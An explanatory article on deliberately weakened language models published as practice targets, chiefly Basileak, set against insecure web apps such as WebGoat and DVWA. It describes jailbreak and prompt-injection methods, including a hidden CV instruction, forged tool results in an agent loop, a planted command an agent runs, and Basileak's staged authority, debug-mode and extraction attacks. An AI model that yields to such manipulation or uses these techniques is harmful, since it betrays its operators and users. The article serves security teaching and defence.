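# Deliberately weakened language models as public training targets, and their dual-use risks

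## What a deliberately weakened language model is

A deliberately weakened language model is one that a developer has trained to give in to manipulation and then published as a target. Students practise attacks on it, and engineers use it to test whether their defences catch attacks. The idea comes from web security, where developers have long published insecure applications for the same purposes. Examples include Basileak, which gives in to manipulation in stages, Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B, which complies with an attack and then explains it, and DV-LLM, a weak model for testing filters. Such releases are dual-use because anyone who can download a weakened model for practice can also use it for tasks it no longer refuses.

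### How a model learns to refuse

Every large language model starts as a base model, which developers train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text taken mostly from the web. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a plain-language guide for researchers, puts the scale of this training at trillions of tokens and hundreds of days of computing. A base model does little except continue text. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since both appear on web pages. It does not consistently refuse any kind of request.

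Two further rounds of training turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on sample conversations that show how an assistant should reply, including some in which the assistant refuses a dangerous request. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of responses, and developers train the model to favor the preferred kind. If a polite refusal is ranked above a harmful answer, the model becomes more likely to refuse.

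*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) gives some evidence about when the change happens. Nguyen showed models an unfinished message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, then measured the probability each model gave to heads and to tails. Across 400 such items, base models from three families gave the two outcomes close to equal probability, while most of the assistant versions favoured the outcome that led to the harmless task. The developer of one model, OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, publishes every intermediate stage of training. In that model, the bias was absent after supervised fine-tuning and appeared at preference training. A sibling model, whose preference data compared the quality of reasoning rather than conduct in conversation, never acquired the bias. The evidence is indirect because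 the test measures a preference rather than refusal, but it suggests that a model picks up this kind of disposition from particular training data.

None of this deletes what the base model learned. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which compares ways of training refusal, cites a 2025 finding that later training changes a model's internal signal for refusing but keeps its representations of knowledge. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on protecting code-writing models, notes from earlier work that a model may still register a request as harmful while complying with it. Refusal is therefore a habit trained on top of knowledge that remains, and a model gains no expertise when it stops refusing. Someone who gets past the refusals can reach only what the model learned earlier, which in a small model may be thin or wrong.

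The habit is fairly easy to disturb. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and companies routinely do it to fit a model to their own work. According to research reviewed in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), safety training mainly alters the first few tokens of a response, and fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples can undo it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning on harmless material for some other task also eroded refusals. In Nguyen's coin test, narrow fine-tuning on risky financial advice or extreme sports made one 8-billion-parameter model favor the harmful side, giving it between 57% and 59% of the probability. A 32-billion-parameter model shifted much less.

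*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* and *RefusalGuard* both propose fine-tuning methods that preserve refusals. These methods help a company that wants to keep its model's safety training intact, but they don't stop someone who wants to remove it, as the maker of a weakened model does for benign reasons.

Outsiders can do this when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine the model's behaviour. Barolo distinguishes proprietary models, whose developers keep the weights, from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download from a platform such as Hugging Face, and from the rarer open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately, copy it and fine-tune it. Guardrails, which are filters or rules outside the model that check its inputs or outputs, stay on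 the developer's servers. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a model not to write insults. A user asks for a scene in which two rival chefs quarrel, and the model writes the insults as dialogue. The user has got around the model's training without involving a third party.

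Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted instructions and untrusted text into a single prompt (*Prompt injection*, a series of posts, 2025). Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot to guard a made-up password, "marmalade", and a visitor gets the chatbot to reveal it by posing as the shop's technician. The chatbot has followed the visitor's text over the shop's instructions, but it hasn't violated its safety training, which doesn't forbid the word "marmalade".

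The attacker may be someone other than the person typing. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it. The system may follow this instruction because a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, without enforcing a boundary between instructions and data. Developers can fix a similar weakness in databases by keeping commands and data apart, but David C thinks language models may never have an equivalent fix.

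The two terms overlap in practice. Many chat applications put some of their safety rules in the owner's instructions, so an injection can work as a jailbreak, as Willison concedes. Course notes from Loyola Marymount University list jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, defines prompt injection broadly enough to include both. Its definition covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's August 2026 list ranks prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications, though it would not make the top ten by recorded incidents alone.

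The narrower definitions are more useful for judging a practice target. Willison warns that a detector trained on known jailbreaks may block a request for a forbidden recipe but let through an email that tells an assistant to forward the sales figures. A student or filter that does well on one kind of attack may not have encountered the other.

### Weakened models and what they resemble

A weakened model is different from an ordinary model inside a badly built application, though the two are easy to confuse. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest built on such applications. The organisers took three ordinary models, which they had not trained to fail, and wrapped each in prompts for jobs such as translation. More than 2,800 people tried to make the models print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers chose those goals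 because a program could score them and because nobody had to produce anything harmful.

A deliberately weakened language model has flaws in its weights. The developer chooses the failures, such as leaking a secret to anyone who claims authority, and fine-tunes the model until it reliably fails in those ways.

A model with a hidden trigger, or backdoor, also carries its fault in the weights, but behaves normally until a particular phrase appears. Organisers of a research competition can plant such a trigger and ask contestants to find it. Such exercises matter because deliberately planted backdoors survived the usual kinds of safety training in work cited by *Beyond Safe Data*.

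An uncensored model is a model that someone has altered or trained to rarely refuse requests, then published for general use. Part of the demand comes from people whose harmless requests other models might refuse. Willison gives the example of a user who worries that asking how to "kill" processes on a server will trigger a safety filter.

| Release | What the publisher intends | What a downloader can do regardless |
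|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model in a badly built application | Show developers how applications fail | Reuse the flawed application; the model refuses as much as it did before |
| Weakened model | Provide a target for practice or for testing filters | Skip the lesson, use whatever the model no longer refuses, or train it further |
| Model with a hidden trigger | Find out whether researchers can detect the trigger | Use the trigger once it is known, or pass the model on without mentioning it |
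| Uncensored model | Let people use a model without refusals | Ask for anything, harmful or not, within the model's ability |

How far a weakened model differs from an uncensored one depends on which safeguards its maker trained it to drop. A model that leaks made-up passwords but still refuses dangerous requests is a chatbot that is bad at keeping secrets, while one that complies with harmful requests in general is an uncensored model, even if it was released for teaching. Narrow fine-tuning can weaken refusals that the maker didn't mean to change, so someone has to test the finished model on requests outside the lesson to find out which kind it is.

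### Measuring whether an attack works

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. If a tester sends 20 attacks and a judge counts 5 of the responses as successes, the rate is 25%. The judge may be a person, another model or a simple search for certain words. In the HackAPrompt contest, Schulhoff and colleagues counted 19,930 successes in 276,506 submissions against ChatGPT, or 7%. Despite this low rate, contestants had beaten nine of the ten challenges within the first few days.

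The gap arises because an attacker can make many attempts at a single goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that many published success rates are the share of goals an attacker reached, not the share of attempts that worked. If each forbidden request has a 20% chance of getting an answer on any one try, the expected success rate with one try per request is 20%. With ten tries per request on the same model, and a request counted as a success if any try works, the expected rate is 89%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The paper's main example is a 2023 comparison that reported 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the second had only one response. With 392 tries, even a request with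 a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time.

The choice of prompts matters just as much. A model that refuses ten dangerous requests and answers ten innocent ones answers 0% of the first set but 50% of the two combined. Chouldechova and colleagues found innocent questions in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, such as how subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities.

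The judge's errors can also distort a comparison. In another of the paper's examples, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. Yet the measured success rate is 46% on average for the first system and 60% for the second. Out of 100 responses from the first system, the judge recognises 38 of the 50 real successes and wrongly counts 8 failures as successes, for a total of 46. On the second, it recognises 45 and wrongly counts 15 failures, for a total of 60. It makes 20 mistakes on each system, but on the first most are missed successes, and on the second most are failures counted as successes. A tester who reports only the judge's overall accuracy would miss this difference.

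Even a carefully measured success rate means little without a control, which is the same request asked plainly. On the set of 160 prompts, plain requests scored between 31% and 52%, depending on the model. A jailbreak that scored 52% on the most compliant of those models would have added nothing. The control also needs as many tries as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues put the plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the more resistant models in the original study, up to 50 times each with the randomness of its responses turned up, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had reached 88% on the same model. Different judges scored the two results, so the five-point gap doesn't reliably measure what the jailbreak added.

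This control matters more for weakened models than for most targets, because their makers trained them to fail. If a model reveals its password to anyone who asks, a student who gets it with an elaborate story hasn't learned whether the story works. Running the same attacks on the original model would show how much of the failure came from the extra training.

Three questions bear on whether such models are worth publishing. The first is what, if anything, they teach people that a text or an ordinary chatbot would not. The second is whether the skill, or the attack itself, carries over to a hardened frontier system, meaning a leading developer's model deployed with safety training, filters, monitoring and account enforcement. The third is how much a release adds to misuse when people can already download uncensored models.

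## Insecure web applications built for practice, and their successors for AI

People learning how attackers break into websites need a website to practice on. Attacking someone else's without permission is usually a crime, and few people own a site as complicated as an online bank's. Since the early 2000s, developers have therefore written deliberately flawed web applications that people can run for free on their own computers.

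### WebGoat, DVWA and Juice Shop

WebGoat is one of the oldest practice applications still in use. Jeff Williams and Bruce Mayhew of Aspect Security developed it as an OWASP project. In November 2002, Curphey announced a test version of the second edition on a mailing list and explained that the name came from "scapegoat" (*OWASP WebGoat V2*, 2002). A few weeks earlier, the same team had released a simpler program called WebMaven, which a team member signing as "bill" described as an "intentionally broken web application" (*OWASP WebGoat release WebMaven v1.0*, 2002).

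Curphey gave two reasons for writing WebGoat. First, most people had a computer at home, but very few had a website, such as an online bookshop, to experiment on. Second, security professionals needed a target with known flaws to test their tools. If a scanner (a program that searches websites for flaws) finds nothing on an ordinary site, either the site is sound or the scanner missed something. WebGoat's flaws are known, so a scanner that finds nothing there has failed. To keep both uses safe and legal, people had to run WebGoat on their own machines.

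OWASP still gives these reasons on WebGoat's page, along with a three-step plan for each lesson. The lesson first explains a flaw, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form and the database runs it. The student then exploits the flaw in an assignment, and the lesson ends with ways to prevent it. The developers added more explanation over time because they no longer wanted students to be "just hacking". They also wrote a companion program, WebWolf, to stand in for the attacker's computer, after workshop participants had trouble telling the attacker's actions from an ordinary user's.

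On the page, OWASP warns that a computer running WebGoat is extremely vulnerable, so users should disconnect it from the internet. By default, WebGoat accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. OWASP also warns that people who try the techniques elsewhere without permission will probably get caught and lose their jobs. Claiming to have been doing research won't help them, it says, because "that is the first thing that all hackers claim". OWASP counts about 637,000 downloads of WebGoat and 173 contributors.

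Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA) followed in December 2008. Packt's *Web Vulnerabilities* credits Ryan Dewhurst with creating it. RandomStorm, a security company and early sponsor, set out three aims in its *Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA) Documentation* (2010): to let professionals test their skills and tools legally, help developers understand how to secure a site, and support classroom teaching.

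DVWA teaches mainly through a setting that changes the security level of the whole application. In one exercise, visitors sign a guestbook that displays their messages to later visitors. At the low level, the code removes characters that could disrupt the database but ignores those with a special meaning in a web page. An attacker can therefore post a small program that runs in the browser of anyone who opens the guestbook, which is called cross-site scripting. At the high level, the code also passes each message through a standard function that makes the browser display these characters as plain text. Students can press a button to view and compare the code for each level. The medium level shows a developer's failed attempt to secure the page. According to De Roo's *Teaching Web Security Through Vulnerabilities* (2026), later versions have a fourth level called "impossible".

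The 2010 version also came with a filter, roughly equivalent to a language model's guardrail, that compared users' input with a list of known attack patterns. Students could turn it on to see what it blocked, then look for ways around it.

RandomStorm told users never to put DVWA on an internet-facing server, "as it will be compromised". By default, the application accepted connections only from the computer it ran on. It included a file to keep search engines from listing it, and it routed links to outside websites through another service so that the owners of those sites wouldn't learn where a copy of DVWA was running. RandomStorm disclaimed responsibility for any server compromised because someone ignored the advice.

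Björn Kimminich started the third application, Juice Shop, in September 2014. Kimminich's employer had been training staff on an application from the time when servers built every web page, but newer sites ran much of their code in the visitor's browser. OWASP's *Why the Juice Shop exists* describes an online juice shop that works except for payment and delivery and has the kinds of flaws real developers leave behind. Players look for flaws in any order rather than following set lessons. The application detects each successful attack and records it on a score board, which players must also find. Hollenbach (2024), in *OWASP Juice Shop 10th anniversary*, recalls that Juice Shop began with about two dozen challenges. De Roo counted 111. Kimminich also invited scanner makers to try their products on it, since many scanners worked poorly on sites that relied heavily on browser code.

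### Whether the practice improves skill

The available studies don't measure how much people learn from these applications, and downloads show only that people want them. To measure learning, a researcher would have to compare students who practised on an insecure application with students who spent the same time on the same material in some other way, then test both groups on attacking or repairing an application that neither had seen.

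*Teaching a Hands-On CTF-Based Web Application Security Course* (2022) describes a course at a Polish university with 16 hours of teaching over eight weeks. It had 51 exercises in eight sets, and most exercises took between 5 and 25 minutes. Students attacked their own private copies of small websites and submitted a hidden string as proof of success. They earned points based on difficulty and speed and could see their rank on a leaderboard. The exercises ran on the university's own system, but the paper recommends DVWA, Juice Shop and a similar application, bWAPP, to teachers who want to recreate them.

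The researchers recorded how many tries each student needed and how long each exercise took, then looked for correlations with the students' results. These can help a teacher spot exercises that are too hard. They can't show that the exercises caused the learning, because a student who already knew the subject would need fewer tries and also get better results. Each exercise came with a video of the solution, which students could watch before they started, so a quick success might reflect skill, earlier experience or remembering the video.

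De Roo's bachelor's thesis at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels compared nine practice applications on several criteria, including "educational effectiveness". De Roo worked from published descriptions and did not install the applications or test any learners. Applications did well if they had tutorials, levels of difficulty, clear documentation and realistic flaws, which are sensible things for a teacher to look for. The thesis concludes that WebGoat's guided lessons suit beginners better than Juice Shop's open-ended challenges, but it doesn't show whether people who finish either one write safer code.

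Companies tend to rely on participation and praise as evidence that their training works. GitHub's *A free hands-on course on AI security* introduces the third season of the Secure Code Game, in which players repair faulty programs. GitHub reports that more than 10,000 developers have used the game "to sharpen their skills" and quotes several who enjoyed it. One back-end developer became more cautious after overlooking a flaw in code that had seemed perfect. This effect is believable, but GitHub chose which players to quote and gives no scores from before and after the game. The 10,000 developers had also played the first two seasons, which had no exercises on language models.

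Practice probably teaches people something, since a student who has broken a guestbook and read the repaired code has seen at least one flaw and its fix. The studies don't establish how much students learn, how long they remember it or whether it helps them on a real site. Anyone who cites the success of WebGoat or DVWA to defend a weakened language model is therefore citing their popularity, not evidence of how well they teach.

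### Practice applications on the open internet

The risks are better documented than the benefits. Noam Yaffe, a security researcher, was checking a client's cloud systems and found a copy of Hackazon, another practice application, among the live systems. Yaffe broke into it through a known flaw and obtained credentials that gave full control of the client's cloud account. Pentera's *When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2026) reports the search that followed.

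Yaffe chose ten widely used practice applications, each with a known flaw that lets an attacker run programs on the server. Yaffe noted recognisable features of each application, such as its browser tab icon, and looked for matches on Shodan and Censys, two search engines for devices connected to the internet. The searches returned more than 10,000 results. After Yaffe removed duplicates, dead addresses and decoys, 1,926 working applications remained on 1,626 servers. Nearly 60% of the servers (974) were hosted on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Yaffe tested only those and collected 109 sets of credentials, or about one for every nine servers.

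Practice applications contain no real accounts, so these credentials came from the servers running them. A company that rents a cloud server can give it its own identity, which lets programs on the server open the company's files or start other servers without anyone typing a password. A program gets temporary credentials by requesting them from an internal address that only the server can reach. This is reasonably safe as long as the company controls every program on the server.

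DVWA removes that control. An attacker first has to log in, which was easy on 334 of the 616 copies of DVWA that Yaffe found (54%), because their owners had kept the default username and password. The attacker can then switch the application to its lowest security level and use the exercise on unsafe file uploads to put a program on the server. That program requests the server's credentials and sends them to the attacker, who can use them without DVWA to do whatever the owner allowed the server to do. Some owners had allowed it to do everything in the account, presumably because that was quicker than working out which permissions a demonstration needed.

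Several of the owners sell security products. Pentera traced a copy of bWAPP to a Cloudflare account, where the credentials gave read access to hundreds of storage areas, though Pentera opened none of them. Credentials from a copy of DVWA gave similar access at F5, and another copy led to full administrative control of an account at Palo Alto Networks. Palo Alto Networks replied that this was an isolated training account with no sensitive data. If so, the company had taken the most important precaution, and the intrusion would have done it little harm. Other accounts held working passwords, private source code and data about real users.

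About 20% of the 616 copies of DVWA contained files attackers had left, including software that mines cryptocurrency at the owner's expense and hidden pages for controlling the server. One script removed competing attackers' files and restored itself if deleted. Pentera couldn't confirm that attackers had reached any of the companies it named.

That 20% covers only the 616 DVWA applications, or about 120 of them. In its press release, Pentera (2026) applied the figure to all the exposed environments, which would make it about 385, and Yaffe did the same in an article for The Hacker News (2026). Help Net Security's *Exposed training apps are showing up in active cloud attacks* correctly limits it to DVWA. An earlier version of the research, E.V.A. Information Security's *When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2025), has the same 1,926 applications but 94 sets of credentials instead of 109. Pentera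 does not explain the increase.

Pentera sells software that tests companies' defences, so it benefits when companies worry about forgotten servers. The basic finding is still credible, since anyone with access to the same search engines can look for these applications, and Pentera reports that the companies it named acknowledged the problem and fixed it. The count doesn't measure how common the mistake is, because copies that people run as instructed don't appear in any search engine, and WebGoat alone has been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times.

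DVWA shows publishers how little a warning achieves. RandomStorm told users in bold type not to put it online and set it up to refuse outside connections. Sixteen years later, hundreds of copies were online, many with the original password.

### Vulnerable applications built on language models

Developers began to build similar targets for language models in 2023. Most of them, including the organisers of HackAPrompt, put the flaw in the application and left the model unchanged.

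dhammon (2023), in *AI Goat*, offers two exercises that run on the player's own computer with Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot model derived from Meta's LLaMA. In the first, the application's instructions contain a secret string and tell the model not to reveal it, and the player tries to talk the model into doing so. In the second, a chatbot turns the player's question into a web address, fetches the page and reports its title. The player has to work out what else the chatbot can reach on the network. Both flaws are mistakes by the application's developer, who gave the model a secret it didn't need and let it fetch addresses without restriction.

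WithSecure Labs' *Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent* (2023) began as a challenge at BSides London, a security conference. It is a banking chatbot built as an agent, which means the model can use tools. One tool identifies the current customer, and another fetches a customer's transactions. The model works in a loop, in which it writes out a plan, requests a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. All of this is text in one prompt, so a player can type something that looks like a tool's result and the model may treat it as real. Players try to see another customer's transactions and to get a user's password. Getting the password requires a SQL injection, in which the player has the model pass a database command to the tool that fetches transactions.

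The target model here is GPT-4, one of the strongest models of its time. WithSecure Labs chose it because the older GPT-3.5 could not use tools reliably, which also makes an agent hard to trick into misusing them.

OWASP's *PwnzzAI*, an insecure website for an imaginary pizza shop, follows WebGoat's lesson format. For each type of weakness, it offers a demonstration, an attack for the student to carry out and a hardened alternative. The exercises cover the ten risks on OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, plus model theft. Students can run them on OpenAI's commercial models or on small open-weight models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 1B.

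The third season of GitHub's game gives more weight to repair. In each of six challenges, the player first gets a model to reveal a secret, then rewrites the application's code and instructions so that the same prompts no longer work. The application must still do its job, so the player can't simply make it refuse every request. Players learn to write firmer instructions, filter the model's input, check its output and have the model review its own response. GitHub adapted the season from an earlier game called HackMerlin, whose creator could adjust or switch off the model's built-in safeguards. GitHub kept the default safeguards on to keep the exercises realistic.

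Universities use such targets too. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course at Portland State University in which students build applications with language models and then attack some insecure ones. In one exercise, an agent can search a set of documents and run commands on a computer. Someone has added a line containing a command to a document about a Pokémon, formatted to look like one of the agent's own planned actions. When a user asks an innocent question about the Pokémon, the agent finds the document and runs the command, and the user may not notice.

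### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Some of the flaws in these AI applications are as definite as those in DVWA. Feng and Baker-Robinson give their students an agent that can run any database command, including one that deletes a table of users. The students then work with a safer version, whose only database tool looks up one user at a time and accepts only letters and numbers as a username. An attacker may still persuade the model to attempt a deletion, but the model no longer has a tool that can do it. The banking chatbot could be repaired in a similar way if the application took the customer's number from the login instead of from the model. Persuading the model would then no longer reveal another customer's transactions.

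David C of the National Cyber Security Centre recommends this kind of protection, and considers the most important step to be assuming that an attacker can confuse the model and using ordinary code to limit what the model can do. One simple rule is that a model reading text from an outsider should have only the outsider's permissions. An assistant that reads emails from strangers would then have no access to tools the strangers couldn't use themselves. Practice applications can teach this rule well, and they need only an ordinary model to do so.

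The analogy is weaker when the fault lies in how the model responds. A student can find the cause of the flaw in DVWA's guestbook by reading the code, and the repair works every time. A model that gives away a password has no such line of code to find. The developer can make the failure less likely by rewording the instructions or training the model further, but it may still happen when a request is worded differently, or when the same request is tried again. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because attackers can rephrase a request in endless ways.

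The makers of AI practice targets have run into this unpredictability. dhammon advises players to check any secret string they get, since the model sometimes makes one up. WithSecure Labs notes that GPT-4 may refuse to show the results of a successful attack and suggests that players experiment until it does.

Attacks that work only some of the time also make it harder for students to learn the right lesson. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time. A student rewrites the application's instructions, tries the attack five more times and sees it fail each time. Even if the new instructions had no effect, all five attempts would fail about 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power), so about one student in six would wrongly conclude that the defence works. In DVWA, the student can read the repaired code and see why the attack fails, but with a model, the student has to repeat the test many times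 before and after the change, which few of these exercises ask for.

For the same reason, security tools are harder to test on a model than on a web application. A scanner either finds the flaw in DVWA's guestbook or misses it, but testing a filter on a model requires comparing results with and without the filter.

Society may also benefit less from teaching prompt injection than it did from teaching SQL injection. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and according to David C, the attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites came to depend on databases without protecting them. A decade of break-ins led to better tools and safer default settings, and the flaw is now rare. Practice applications taught the attack to attackers as well as developers, but because developers could also learn a complete remedy, the technique is now of little use to attackers. Prompt injection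 may never have such a remedy, so teaching it can help developers limit what models are able to do but may not make the attack obsolete.

The harm also falls on different people. A successful attack on Juice Shop yields the records of imaginary customers. An application left exposed mainly harms its host, as happened to the owners of the DVWA servers that attackers used to mine cryptocurrency. Other people can be harmed too, since some of those servers also held hacking tools for later use and some cloud accounts contained other people's data. An owner can prevent nearly all of this harm by keeping the application on an isolated machine.

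A language model's output can itself be harmful. If the exercise is to extract a made-up password, as in AI Goat and GitHub's game, the password is worthless and the comparison with Juice Shop is fair. But if the exercise is to get past a model's refusal to help with fraud, success produces advice on fraud that the player can use. Disconnecting the computer from the internet protects the computer, but the player can still read the answer, and no company is monitoring the conversation. The harm is limited by what the designers choose to let the model reveal and how much knowledge it contains.

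Ordinary models are therefore safer practice targets in most respects, but they are harder to teach with. They resist some attacks for reasons unrelated to the lesson, and an exercise written for one model may not work on another. A teacher who uses a commercial model also depends on its developer not to change it mid-course. Training the weakness into an open-weight model avoids these problems because the target stays the same and fails reliably, but it also fails reliably for anyone else who downloads it.

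## Basileak, a model that gives way in stages

Basileak is a chatbot that plays a character called the Failed Samurai. It guards a vault of made-up secrets and gives them up when a player manipulates it in the right way. Its makers trained this weakness into Falcon 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, so the flaw is in the model, not in an application around it. OWASP's *Basileak*, the project's page, compares the chatbot to DVWA and describes it as a sparring partner for people learning prompt injection.

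Basileak's makers say they built it because nobody can responsibly try aggressive attacks on systems that real customers depend on, and because fixed sets of test prompts don't reproduce a conversation in which one side is trying to con the other. Neither reason strictly requires a weakened model, since players of AI Goat hold such conversations with an ordinary model on their own computers. The better argument for training a weakness into the model is that it then fails reliably.

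### The project and its files

BlackUnicorn Security contributed Basileak to the OWASP Foundation, which now maintains it as a project led by Julien Pottiez. The OWASP name may suggest more outside scrutiny than the model has had. According to OWASP's *Project Handbook*, projects at the lowest level, Incubator, can use the OWASP brand while their leaders are working out whether the idea is sound. Higher levels are for more reliable projects. Basileak's page doesn't list the project's level, and the only test result there is the project's own.

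Anyone can download Basileak's weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that also covers Falcon 7B. Two versions run on Ollama and llama.cpp, free programs for using language models on a personal computer. The full version is 13.8 gigabytes. The other stores each weight less precisely and is 4.8 gigabytes, small enough for many laptops. OWASP also lists a version for Hugging Face's programming library, which developers commonly use for further fine-tuning.

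### Six stages

The game has six stages, S0 to S5. OWASP names the technique for each stage but doesn't describe it, so the explanations here use each term's usual meaning in security.

At S0, the Sealed Gate, the model refuses, which shows the player what an ordinary refusal looks like. At S1, the player claims to be someone with the authority to know the secret. At S2, the player asks for a redacted copy. The model has to work with the secret to produce one, and it may leave too much visible. At S3, the player pretends to switch on a debug mode, a setting that lets engineers see a program's inner workings. The model has no such setting, but it may respond as if it did.

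S4 is about enumeration, or getting a list of what the vault contains. A list can look harmless, but the player learns from it what to ask for next. S5, the Unsealing, is about sequential extraction, in which the player collects a secret in pieces, none of which seems worth protecting.

A player who succeeds at a stage gets a flag, the hidden string that proves it, and a hint about the next stage. This makes Basileak closer to WebGoat's guided lessons than to Juice Shop's open-ended challenges. DVWA lets a student try the same attack against progressively better code. In Basileak, the defences are supposed to get stronger from stage to stage, but the technique also changes, so a player who gets stuck at S4 can't easily tell whether the defence is better or the new technique is harder to use.

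The player also cannot repair the flaw the way players can in GitHub's game, because there is no faulty line of code. A teacher could instead have students write firmer instructions or build a filter around the model, then repeat the attacks. OWASP suggests one such exercise, using Basileak to teach defensive prompt design.

Conversation length is also limited. *Falcon-7B*, the model card from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, lists a sequence length of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Unless Basileak's makers extended this, the instructions, the player's messages and the model's responses all have to fit within it. That is enough for a short attempt to con the model, but not for practising attacks that hide an instruction in a long report.

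### Twelve attack categories and the habits they exploit

Basileak's makers trained it to fail against twelve categories of attack. Most resemble ways of conning people, and some fit more than one group.

| Human weakness | Categories | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to authority | Authority claims, compliance pressure, safety framing | Claims a senior role, or says that rules or safety require the disclosure |
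| Urgency | Urgency framing, incident response framing | Says there is no time to check, often because of an emergency |
| Trust in official formats and routines | Formal formatting, redaction requests, summarization attacks, "tool trust fall" | Makes the request look like paperwork, a routine office task or the output of a trusted program |
| No close human equivalent | Roleplay injection, debug-mode requests, instructions to ignore earlier instructions | Exploits the model's tendency to continue whatever text it receives |

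Researchers who study persuasion use similar categories. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents sway one another, counts presenting a request as backed by legitimate higher-level rules as an appeal to authority. It classes a threat attached to the decision as coercion, so "compliance pressure" could fall under either category, depending on what the player writes. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for analysing persuasive text, groups urgency with scarcity because a deadline or limited supply pushes people to decide quickly.

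The resemblance to human weaknesses goes beyond the names. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven principles of persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompts asked for help making regulated drugs, and each persuasive prompt was paired with a control of similar length and tone without the persuasion. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Attributing the request to a famous expert instead of a stranger raised it from 25% to 35%, and adding a countdown raised it from 54% to 63%.

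The largest increase in that study, from 47% to 83%, came from getting the model to answer an easier, related request first. Basileak's last stage is similar, since a player who asks for a secret in pieces also starts with a small step. Meincke and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on how they worded each prompt, so the figures are not a ranking of the principles.

The study therefore gives some support to a course built around authority, urgency and small steps. *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, a Knowledge at Wharton article on the research, also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with one request 6% of the time when it came from an unknown woman and 66% of the time when it came from the user's sister. None of Basileak's twelve categories is an appeal to family or friendship, so the course teaches a useful selection of the ways to sway a model, but not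 all of them.

### What 74.5 out of 100 means

In the project's own test, the current version of Basileak, R4, scored 74.5 out of 100, which its makers grade as a C. They ran 50 prompts on the compressed version of the model. A higher score means that the model fails more reliably at the intended points, so a perfectly secure model would score badly.

A score of 74.5% on 50 prompts works out to 37.25 successes, so some prompts must have earned partial credit or counted for more than others. The result applies only to the compressed version of the model. Compression stores the weights less precisely, which can change a model's responses, and OWASP gives no score for the full version.

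Fifty prompts leave a lot of uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that the usual method gives margins of error that are far too small on tests of this size. If each prompt had been scored only as pass or fail, and 37 had passed, a method better suited to small samples would give a 95% range of about 60% to 84% for the true pass rate. If the next version scored 80, its makers couldn't be confident that it failed as intended more often. Individual categories are even harder to judge, since an even split would give each about four prompts. An attack that works only half the time would succeed on all four in about one test out of 16.

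To teach a technique, a practice model has to fail reliably when players use it and usually resist when they don't. Imagine two models, Ash and Birch, that both give up a flag in 75% of conversations where the player uses the right technique. When the player just asks, Ash gives it up in 10% of conversations and Birch in 70%. Only Ash teaches the technique, because a student attacking Birch would do nearly as well without it. Basileak's rubric may penalise some leaks to players who just ask, since the model is supposed to refuse at S0, but one overall score doesn't show how well the model separates good attempts from poor ones.

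A perfect score could show that Basileak is ready for a class, but not that anyone learns from it, because no learner takes part in the test. The project reports no data on learners, so Basileak, like WebGoat and DVWA, lacks this evidence of teaching value.

### Fake secrets and untested weights

The vault represents a mistake that real companies make. They put a chatbot's rules in a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's first message that users aren't meant to see. According to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), many system prompts also contain credentials. In 2023, someone used prompt injection to extract Bing Chat's whole system prompt, including the chatbot's codename, "Sydney", and the rules for its behaviour.

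Basileak's secrets are all fake flags. OWASP states that the model contains no real credentials, access keys or sensitive data, so a player who captures every flag can't use them to steal anything. This precaution is sensible and takes little away from the lesson, because a made-up password shows just as well as a real one that a model can leak. However, using fake flags doesn't limit what else the model's weights can produce.

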